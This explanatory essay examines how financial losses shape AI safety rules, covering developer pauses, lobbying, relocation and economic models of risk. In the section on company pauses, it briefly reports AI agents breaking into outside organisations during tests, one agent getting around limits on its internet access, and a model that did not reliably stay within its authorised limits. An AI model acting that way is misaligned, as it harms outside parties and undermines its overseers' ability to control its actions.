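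Suppose a rule has reduced a developer's assets to $8 billion, and the developer must repay $10 billion next year. If it acts cautiously, the lenders get everything and the shareholders get nothing. It could instead release a powerful AI agent before it finishes testing. The release has a 20 percent chance of increasing the assets to $15 billion and an 80 percent chance of reducing them to $4 billion.

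| | Cautious plan | Early release (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Company's assets | $8 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Shareholders receive | nothing | $1 billion |
| Lenders receive | $8 billion | $5.2 billion |

The early release destroys $1.8 billion of value on average, yet the shareholders prefer it. The table also leaves out harm to the public. If the agent caused $30 billion of damage, the company could pay only a small part of it, so that risk would hardly affect the shareholders' decision.

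Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay for the harm it might cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists this, financial distress and the hope of a government bailout as reasons companies may take too little care. Insurance may not solve the problem. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Even a financially healthy developer can therefore leave the largest losses to others, though it has more of its own money to lose than a failing one.

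American savings and loan associations behaved this way in the 1980s. Many were insolvent but stayed open and made risky loans with government-insured deposits, and taxpayers paid much of the cost. Frontier AI has no equivalent case, because no leading developer has come close to insolvency after a safety rule.

Anthropic seems a long way from this point. By thezvi's count, it had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised before its listing brought in more. But NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default.

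Some companies might become more careful as they weakened. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs might avoid anything that could destroy the company, and lenders might demand a say in its decisions. A training ban would also remove one way to gamble, but shareholders might then prefer other risks, such as cutting spending on security or secretly breaking the rule.

### Why a developer might refuse to pause alone

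A developer that pauses alone still has to pay for its chips while its rivals improve their products. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic tells investors its safety precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind closed ones on average. A developer that released nothing for half a year could therefore lose many of its customers, even to free models.

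An industry-wide pause would cost each developer less. The table shows invented figures for changes in the value of a developer with one rival of similar size.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | −$5 billion | −$20 billion |
| Developer continues | +$6 billion | −$8 billion |

The −$8 billion when neither pauses is the expected cost of a serious accident, which would turn customers and governments against the whole industry. Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, yet both would lose less if they paused together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* identifies the same problem in AI, where developers compete for market share but depend on a common reputation that any one of them could ruin. A developer can therefore sincerely support an industry-wide pause and still refuse to pause first.

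Anthropic's public statements mostly follow this logic. In June 2026, it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. The company had just filed a confidential draft for its stock-market listing (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). Its suggestion depended on other developers worldwide agreeing and on some means of enforcement (Bloomberg, 2026, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*). In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down for "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

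In its listing documents, Anthropic commits to letting outside evaluators work inside the company but treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do, thezvi reports. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company also tells investors its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. According to eido-askayo's *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), the new version also describes some future safeguards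 as difficult or impossible without collective action.

It is hard to tell how much the prospect of financial loss influenced this change. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, observes that Anthropic weakened the policy in several steps, each at a higher valuation. But the original version already let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them, so it was worried about competition when it had much less money at stake. The newsletter Memorandum finds Anthropic's reasoning coherent, but points out that participants in every arms race have used the same reasoning to explain why they couldn't stop.

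### The pauses that companies did make

Despite these incentives, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without a law requiring it. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it then paused for two weeks some of the training it was using to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from practice tasks, until 28 August.

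Anthropic's agents had also breached outside organisations. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, Amodei described a separate delay of at least six weeks to its next model.

OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. According to the Associated Press and Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use that gave them access to tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported.

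Developers have sometimes paused voluntarily despite the prospect of financial loss. Most of these pauses were short or covered only part of the company's work, and OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling older models. Both companies also had a financial reason to stop, since another break-in might have driven away customers or brought a stricter rule. The cancelled release probably cost OpenAI the most, but no figure is public. None of these cases shows that a developer would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

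A company can also hold back a finished model. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because of the model's hacking abilities. The essay *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* regards this as a strong signal, because Anthropic might have given up revenue and market share. It then imagines Anthropic pausing capabilities work alone for three months and letting outsiders verify the pause. But members of the programme paid five times the price of Anthropic's Opus model, Buntz reports, although Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use. Restricting access may therefore have cost Anthropic much less than a full pause would.

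When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei went beyond the listing documents. He promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He didn't make it conditional on what other companies do.

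Anthropic's new shareholders can't easily stop the company from pausing development. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the founders jointly control 50.1 percent of the vote and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the public interest. But the founders own a lot of the company, so they would also lose money if its value fell. Shareholders who dislike a pause can still sell, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

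Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI is waiting until 2027 to list its shares so that it can see how the market receives other listings. That is an ordinary commercial reason, although the delay is sometimes taken as another sign of restraint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a 2026 listing "ill-advised". Staying private might spare the company some pressure from new shareholders during a pause, but it would also leave it with less money to survive one.

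The risk is therefore greatest when a developer most needs to stop. If it discovered a problem that took a year to fix, it would have to choose between endangering the public and losing its business. Short pauses cost less and may reduce risk by giving researchers time to check a model. Anthropic acknowledges that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

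### Moving abroad

A developer could try to escape a national rule by training its models in another country. It could move its researchers and model weights fairly quickly, but not its buildings. In the first section's example, a training ban reduced the value of an $8.2 billion campus by $1.5 billion. If the owner moved the chips, it might have to spend about $2.6 billion on another building and power connection, and it would earn nothing from the chips during the move. It would probably do better to leave them in place and use them for inference.

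Choosing a different country for the next data center campus would cost much less than moving an existing one. A rule might therefore have little effect on where companies train this year but a large effect on where they build three years from now.

Governments can make it harder for developers to move abroad to avoid safety rules. The United States could use its export powers to stop chips or weights from leaving the country, and apply a rule to every model sold to Americans, wherever the developer trained it. A developer that moved might also lose government contracts and its customers' trust.

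No frontier developer is known to have moved its training to avoid a safety rule, so the idea that one would is also conjecture. The nearest case is Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. They did this in response to export controls, but it shows that developers will use computing in another country when they can't get it at home.

Customers can move much faster than companies. TechCentral.ie reports that at Vercel, a platform that sends software developers' requests to different AI models, open models' share of the text processed rose from 13 percent in April 2026 to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform, so its best customers had mostly stayed. Users could switch to foreign models just as quickly if a safety rule held back American ones, although no safety rule caused the shift at Vercel.

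Relocation would increase risk if the new country had weaker supervision, or if the move made it easier for spies to steal model weights. The rule could still reduce risk compared with no rule, because building a new campus takes time and some developers would stay.

### After a restriction takes effect

After a ban on training ended, developers could use their chips to train models again. This stored-up capacity is sometimes called a compute overhang.

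Suppose a ban lasts two years but doesn't slow anything else. Computing capacity grows by 50 percent a year, and training methods become twice as efficient every year. When the ban ends, developers have 2.25 times as many chips and get four times as much out of each one, so they could immediately start training runs with nine times as much effective computation as before. They might make two years of progress in a few months, which would leave safety researchers little time to study the models in between.

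The surge would be smaller if the ban also discouraged investment and research. If capacity grew 20 percent a year and efficiency 40 percent, effective computation would rise only 2.8 times over two years (1.2² × 1.4²). This lower figure is probably more accurate for a strict ban, because falling rents would discourage companies from buying chips, and researchers couldn't test new methods in large training runs. The years of safety work during the ban might also be worth more than the time lost in the surge. Nobody has seen a ban of this kind begin or end, so the size of any surge is conjecture.

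Cheap chips could also end up with less careful buyers. A cloud company that turns away a suspicious customer can easily replace it when computing is scarce, but in a glut it loses the rent. That loss would be especially hard for a neocloud struggling to repay its loans, and a lender that seized its chips might sell them to whoever offered the most. Few buyers have enough power and cooling to run large clusters, which limits the danger, but running a stolen or downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training it.

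Developers might also check their customers less carefully. Anthropic already warns that its checks vary with how customers access its models, NDTV Profit reports. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 targets. A ban on training new models wouldn't prevent such attacks, and a developer short of money might be reluctant to tighten its checks if that meant losing sales.

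A developer whose revenue fell might also dismiss safety staff, because safety research costs money immediately while competitors share many of its benefits. But a ban could instead increase safety work if researchers who could no longer train new models moved to it, or if the company needed safety results to get permission to resume training. There is little evidence either way. Anthropic's withdrawn models came back within three weeks, and the other pauses were too recent or too limited to show how a developer's staffing would change over several years.

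## How prospective losses influence safety policy

Companies that expect a rule to cost them money can try to stop it by paying for lobbying and election campaigns. Even without this pressure, governments may resist the rule because they fear its effect on economic growth, pensions and share prices. And if enough companies build data centres despite a threatened rule, the government may decide that imposing it has become too expensive. The events of 2026 provide plenty of evidence of campaign spending and economic worries, but very little of governments abandoning threatened rules.

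### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

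According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Leading the Future followed the example of a cryptocurrency super PAC. The method is to raise a very large fund, spend it against candidates who want strict rules, and support friendly candidates in both parties. This can work even where the network spends nothing, because a politician who sees a colleague lose may quietly drop a bill.

Campaigns against safety rules are cheap compared with the losses those rules could cause. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more. If a rule would cost the group's donors $10 billion, that campaign would pay for itself by lowering the chance of the rule being adopted by about half a percentage point.

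The results are hard to interpret. Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, with two races still undecided, but many were running in safe seats. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and ten of its 17 candidates won. The networks' biggest contest was a June primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

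After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The biggest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

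Some donors then pulled back. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI's employees, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Donors also could not rely on the candidates they had helped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

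Counting all political spending by technology billionaires would exaggerate the industry's campaign against AI rules. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, NDTV Profit reports, but he had interests besides AI and supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans.

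The industry's political network could block a bill by keeping a few senators on its side, even if it failed to choose the new Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will have 56 seats, so they need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill.

### Lobbying between elections

Two earlier cases suggest that lobbying can work. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI companies to document and review their most advanced models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that many technology companies fought the bill after spending 2023 saying they wanted regulation. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy". Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it singled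 out the largest models without considering how people would use them.

After the April 2025 export rule left Nvidia with unsold H20 chips, Jensen Huang lobbied the administration for months. In December, according to Lau and colleagues, it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Close ties to a president can therefore help a company win an exemption from rules that reduce its sales.

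### How much growth depends on AI

Governments have their own reasons to protect AI investment, including its contribution to economic growth. The consultancy Oxford Economics attributes about a third of American growth to AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). The investment firm Apollo gives a much higher figure in *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, calculating that AI investment contributed 1.3 percentage points of the roughly 2 percent total growth over three quarters. Apollo finances AI chips, so it has an interest in the boom.

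Counting AI investment alone makes the economy look more dependent on AI than it is, because much of the equipment comes from abroad:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and GDP stays the same. Economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) finds that the contributions of computer and software investment and of AI-related imports were about equal in size in the third quarter of 2026, so they largely cancelled out.

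Statisticians subtract imports from GDP only because the investment figure already includes them, so the subtraction does not mean that AI imports hold growth back. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* concludes that they do, citing an estimate that they took 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter. A rule that stopped companies buying foreign chips would reduce both investment and imports, and might barely change GDP at first.

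Halting construction would have a larger direct effect because American workers put up the buildings, though some of them would find other work. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since early 2025.

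The stock market may matter more. Consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent annual rate in the third quarter, although total wages, adjusted for inflation, had risen only 0.6 percent over the year. The National Memo attributes the difference to richer households spending their stock market gains. Much of the gain came from AI, since chip companies alone accounted for more than half of the S&P 500's rise earlier in 2026.

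The effect on household spending would depend on how long share prices stayed down. If households cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar of share value they lose, a lasting fall of $2.5 trillion, about the size of the one on 5 November, would reduce spending by $75 billion a year, or roughly a quarter of a percent of US output. A reduction of that size could worry a government, though it would not cause a recession by itself.

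The OECD modelled a much worse case in December. Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* reports that a crash in AI shares combined with high energy prices would lower world growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027. A safety rule could set off such a crash, but this figure would overstate the rule's effect because it also includes the energy shock.

### Why Trump rejects restrictions

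President Trump has directly linked AI rules to the economy. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, he wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that he also argued AI and data centres could become a bigger source of growth than oil, gold or the internet. On 29 October, five days before the elections, the government announced that the economy had grown at a 3.4 percent annual rate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Trump's response that the country was doing "unbelievably well".

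He also argued that the government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was pleased by the campaign against AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson similarly warned that hasty regulation would lose the race to China, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

Concern about China explains Trump's record better than concern about investors' losses does. American companies lost money from both the suspension of Anthropic's models, which officials linked to foreign military use, and the November limits on renting chips to Chinese developers. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that, days after the November restriction, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". He seems willing to impose losses on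 American companies if he thinks this will weaken China, but not if it might slow American development.

Share prices may still influence Trump. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says he regards AI as an engine of the stock market. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in value after Huang resigned. Trump then pressed its board to reinstate Huang, and it did. But Trump was also close to Huang, so it's unclear how much the share price mattered.

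### Threats that become too expensive to carry out

A policy is time-inconsistent when a government has good reason to announce it but won't want to carry it out when the time comes. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that doesn't want anyone to build there may say it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes worthwhile, so people who expect this will build.

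Suppose ten companies are each considering a $1 billion training site that would be worth $1.3 billion if training stayed legal and nothing if it didn't. A ban would prevent an average of $8 billion in harm, however many sites there were. If the government bans training before construction starts, the country gives up $0.3 billion in profit per site, or $3 billion in total, so the ban is worthwhile. If the government waits until all ten sites are finished, the construction money is gone with or without a ban, and a ban would destroy the sites' full value of $13 billion. A government comparing that loss with the $8 billion in harm would not impose the ban.

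Whether a company's site is safe from a ban depends on how many other companies build. The government would impose a ban that cost $7.8 billion, as it would with six finished sites, but not one that cost $9.1 billion, as it would with seven. A company that expects at least six others to build can safely build too, so all ten may build without anyone promising compensation.

The threat to ban training is more believable if the sites have another use. If each site would still be worth $0.9 billion for running finished models, a ban would destroy only $0.4 billion per site, or $4 billion in all, and the government would carry it out. Because AI chips can also run finished models, governments should be less likely to back down than if the chips could only train them.

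There is little evidence that AI companies are investing because they expect governments to back down, since strong demand would also explain their spending. Governments have retreated from AI rules. The AI Now Institute describes European officials withdrawing a planned law on AI liability and seeking flexibility in rules already agreed. But it attributes this to elections, security concerns and American pressure, not to the amount companies had already invested.

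Some politicians are trying to commit in advance to no bailout if the AI bubble bursts. Progressive members of the House introduced a resolution to that effect on 29 October, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Even if the House adopted it, a later Congress could ignore it when faced with failing banks.

Governments find it hard to keep promises not to regulate. Trump can promise light rules only until his term ends in January 2029, while a data centre building may last for decades. His successor could restrict a finished building, and its owners couldn't move it abroad. Large AI investments can therefore protect their owners from regulation or make them an easier target for it, depending partly on whether more voters own AI shares or dislike living near data centres.

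### Voters and lawmakers who were not deterred

The November elections are the best evidence that the prospect of financial losses doesn't always stop regulation. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending.

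The Democrats' victory is weaker evidence of support for limits on frontier models. The exit poll covered AI and data centres together, and many people object to data centres because of electricity bills. HR NEWS noted just before the election that AI did not rank high among the issues deciding people's votes. Voters were also unhappy about fuel prices, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

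Falling share prices do not seem to have deterred Congress from pursuing AI rules. Lawmakers kept strengthening their proposals after AI shares fell in September and again on 5 November. Lori Trahan added audit and disclosure requirements to the FRONTIER Act, and more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus. In early December, Bernie Sanders called AI development a national emergency.

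But members of Congress may have expected Trump to veto anything strict, which would let them please voters without risking a market crash. A veto override vote held shortly after a large fall in share prices would be a much better test.

### How well a theory of climate politics fits AI

The political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale offer a way to understand these alliances in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021). They describe climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that speed up climate change, such as coal plants, and owners of assets that it threatens, such as beach houses. Climate change and climate policy both alter the value of these assets. The contest becomes "existential" when owners could lose everything. But as fossil-fuel assets lose value, their owners also lose the money behind their political power,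 so later policies may face less resistance.

Parts of this fit AI well. When investors feared a slowdown in September, chip shares fell and many software shares rose, so restricting frontier AI would benefit some owners at others' expense. People living near data centres have also organised to protect their homes and electricity bills, much as owners of coastal property might demand climate policy.

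The theory doesn't explain which side the AI companies took. A simple version of it would predict that developers oppose restrictions while the companies AI threatens pay for the campaign to impose them. Instead, Anthropic and its chief executive helped fund the campaign for stronger rules, and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against them. (Anthropic gave its money to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it went to elections.)

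One explanation is that a dangerous AI system threatens its developer's own business, whereas rising seas don't destroy an oil company's wells. The developer therefore has a reason to want rules that bind everyone, like the two rivals in the previous section's example.

Political power also declines differently in AI than in climate politics. Leading the Future lost expected donations because employees and the public were angry, even though its donors were still rich. But chips go out of date so quickly that a rule discouraging new purchases could shrink the group of owners opposing it within a few years. AI politics might then change faster than climate politics has, though no lasting rule exists to test this.

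### Do large developers want rules that keep rivals out?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for regulation, and critics suspect their motives. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the L.A. Times that the two companies had grown large enough to encourage regulation and control what it looks like. If they succeed, he said, "they can prevent competition". Vice President JD Vance said their requests felt like a Trojan horse (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

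Rules can favour large companies. If every developer had to spend $100 million a year on audits, the cost would be about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20 percent of the revenue of a start-up that earns $500 million. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but a growing company would then have to pay the whole cost when it crossed the threshold.

A limit on growth would also protect the leaders. If growth is capped at 50 percent a year, and a developer with 4 gigawatts of training capacity and a rival with 0.5 gigawatts both grow at that rate, the leader stays eight times as large. A fixed limit on capability would have the opposite effect, because the leaders would have to stop while everyone else caught up. Open models are about four months behind, so the leaders could soon lose their main advantage. Luria's charge is therefore plausible for audits and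 growth limits, but not for a fixed capability limit that applies equally to every developer.

Large developers' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether they use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 even though the bill covered only the largest companies, and Anthropic first opposed it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that only wanted to burden small rivals would have had no reason to support such a law, and one that wanted to control the rules might also have fought it. On the other hand, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic whether or not its competitors did the same, and Altman wrote that pacing would be "well worth this cost", neither of which would keep anyone out of the market.

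David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, suggested a different selfish motive. He said AI companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. A federal standard could help them in court if judges treated compliance as evidence of reasonable care. According to the AI Now Institute, a California bill, SB 813, would go further by letting developers certify their own models as safe and use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits.

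The details of a bill are better evidence of whether it would be effective or harmful than a company's reasons for supporting it, because a company can support a harmless rule for selfish reasons or an ineffective one for sincere reasons. Lawmakers should be most suspicious when a developer asks for rules with high fixed costs, exemptions for existing models or protection from lawsuits.

### Restricting AI early or late

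If money at risk makes rules harder to pass, governments should find it easier to restrict AI early. In the example above, a ban costs $3 billion before construction but $13 billion once all ten companies have built, which gives them much more reason to resist. Sinha (2025) argues in *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* that regulation would restrain unsustainable valuations. If so, an early rule would also leave investors with less to lose from later ones.

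Early rules rest on weaker evidence, though. The technology scholar David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody can foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the harms are clear, changing it has become difficult and expensive.

Waiting can be the better choice if it reveals whether the danger is real. Suppose the $8 billion of average harm comes from a 20 percent chance of a $40 billion accident. Banning training now would cost $3 billion whether or not the danger exists. If the government waits for clear evidence, it has a 20 percent chance of having to impose a $13 billion ban, for an average cost of $2.6 billion. Clear evidence of danger would also keep the government from abandoning the later ban, because $13 billion is more than the $8 billion average harm but less than the $40 billion of harm that would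 then be certain.

Waiting for stronger evidence costs less than acting early only if the evidence arrives before an accident. If the danger is real and the chance that the accident comes first is above 5 percent, waiting costs more than $3 billion on average. Governments that expect little warning should therefore act early, even on weak evidence.

Experience so far doesn't show that early rules are easier to pass. Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, when companies had invested far less than they had by 2026. The members of Congress who opposed the bill worried about the state's future as a centre of innovation, so politicians can object to losing hoped-for growth as well as money already spent. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also came when investment was much lower, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

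Investment reached record levels in 2026, but support for rules also grew because data centres were spreading and AI agents had broken into real companies. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal regulation than a year earlier because the public had become more engaged and several states had passed their own laws. This investment may have strengthened the industry's opposition to rules, but it also paid for the data centres and models that turned many voters against the industry.

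## Weighing the losses, and writing rules that cause fewer of them

A government deciding whether to adopt a safety rule should compare the rule's cost to society with the harm it would prevent. Investors' losses are only part of that cost, and some of those losses shouldn't count. A government that decides to adopt a rule can reduce the losses by changing when the rule starts or what it covers, though most such changes leave some of the danger in place.

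### Which losses should count

Money already spent is a sunk cost. No decision can recover it, so it is no reason to continue a project. Suppose a builder has spent $6 billion on a campus and needs another $2.2 billion to finish it. If a new rule cuts the finished campus's value to $1.5 billion, finishing it would lose a further $0.7 billion. If the campus would still be worth $3.5 billion, the builder should finish it, even though the builder will never recover the full $8.2 billion.

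The same reasoning applies to governments. The roughly $1.3 trillion that four companies have spent since 2023 is not a reason to let them train dangerous models, but the value their chips and buildings can still produce does count. In the previous section, the loss from banning ten finished training sites was the $13 billion of future value the ban would destroy, not the $10 billion the companies had spent on construction.

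Lost benefits to users also count, although they don't appear in any company's accounts. If a model priced at $1,000 a year does $5,000 worth of work for a customer in that time, delaying it by a year costs that customer $4,000. With ten million such customers, the loss is $40 billion. Transfers between companies don't count, because one gains what the other loses.

Suppose a long pause in training costs investors $1 trillion, but half of that reaches other people through cheaper computing and extra sales for competitors. Users also miss $0.3 trillion of benefits from better models. The social loss is then $0.5 trillion + $0.3 trillion, or $0.8 trillion.

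### When mistakes are hard to reverse

Rapid growth in AI use is worth a lot to investors but may be too fast for everyone else. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which every sector can use either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. The more capable it is by then, the greater the damage, and some sectors can't switch back to the old technology. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

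In this model, a sector should adopt the new technology when:

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors that adopted it can't stop using it, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent.

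The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, the best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8 percent, the best path takes almost 60 years. The paper's formula implies that after 30 years, 29 percent of sectors should be using the new technology if it improves at the lower rate, but only 14 percent if it improves at the higher one. Adoption should be slower at the higher rate because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and a short delay matters little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should instead adopt a faster-improving technology sooner.

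In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Some of the income investors would lose under a safety rule may therefore come from uses that do society more harm than good, and losing that income is not a social loss.

A tax on each sector, equal to the expected damage that its companies don't bear, would correct the problem. Governments may not know enough to set so many taxes, so Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a "regulatory sandbox". Companies could use the technology freely in sectors where it can do little harm, but would have to wait until a set date to use it in other sectors.

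Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which would weaken the case for waiting. Early use might also increase the danger. Their model covers the spread of AI through the economy and leaves out chips, data centres and training runs, so it supports caution about the speed of adoption, but governments can't use it to decide where to set a training cap.

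### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what chance of human extinction people should accept in return for much higher living standards. In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed risk of killing everyone. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. People should keep using the AI as long as:

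yearly risk × value of a year of life (in years of consumption) < yearly growth

If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the left side is 6 percent, so they should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent, so they should stop at once. Jones calls both risks "completely made up", yet the best decision depends on which one is used.

Even at the lower risk, people should eventually stop using the AI, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number called gamma (γ). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and people should use the AI for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer but would have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57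 percent richer and would have faced a 4 percent chance of extinction.

The second model treats AI as a single gamble. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that people should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For γ of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people soon have little use for more money. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people can weigh years of life gained directly against years lost. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. A safety rule that delayed new medicines could therefore do far more harm than one that delayed better office software.

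A rule that delays AI may be easier to justify than one that prevents it permanently. Jones notes that waiting could be best while safety research is still lowering the risk, but leaves this possibility out of the calculations. An online essay that extends the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, considers pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, the author found that pausing was optimal in some cases.

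### How large a reduction in risk would justify the cost

Neither model directly answers whether a particular rule is worth its cost. A break-even sum comes closer, because it shows how much the rule would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe:

break-even fall in probability = social loss from the rule ÷ harm from the catastrophe

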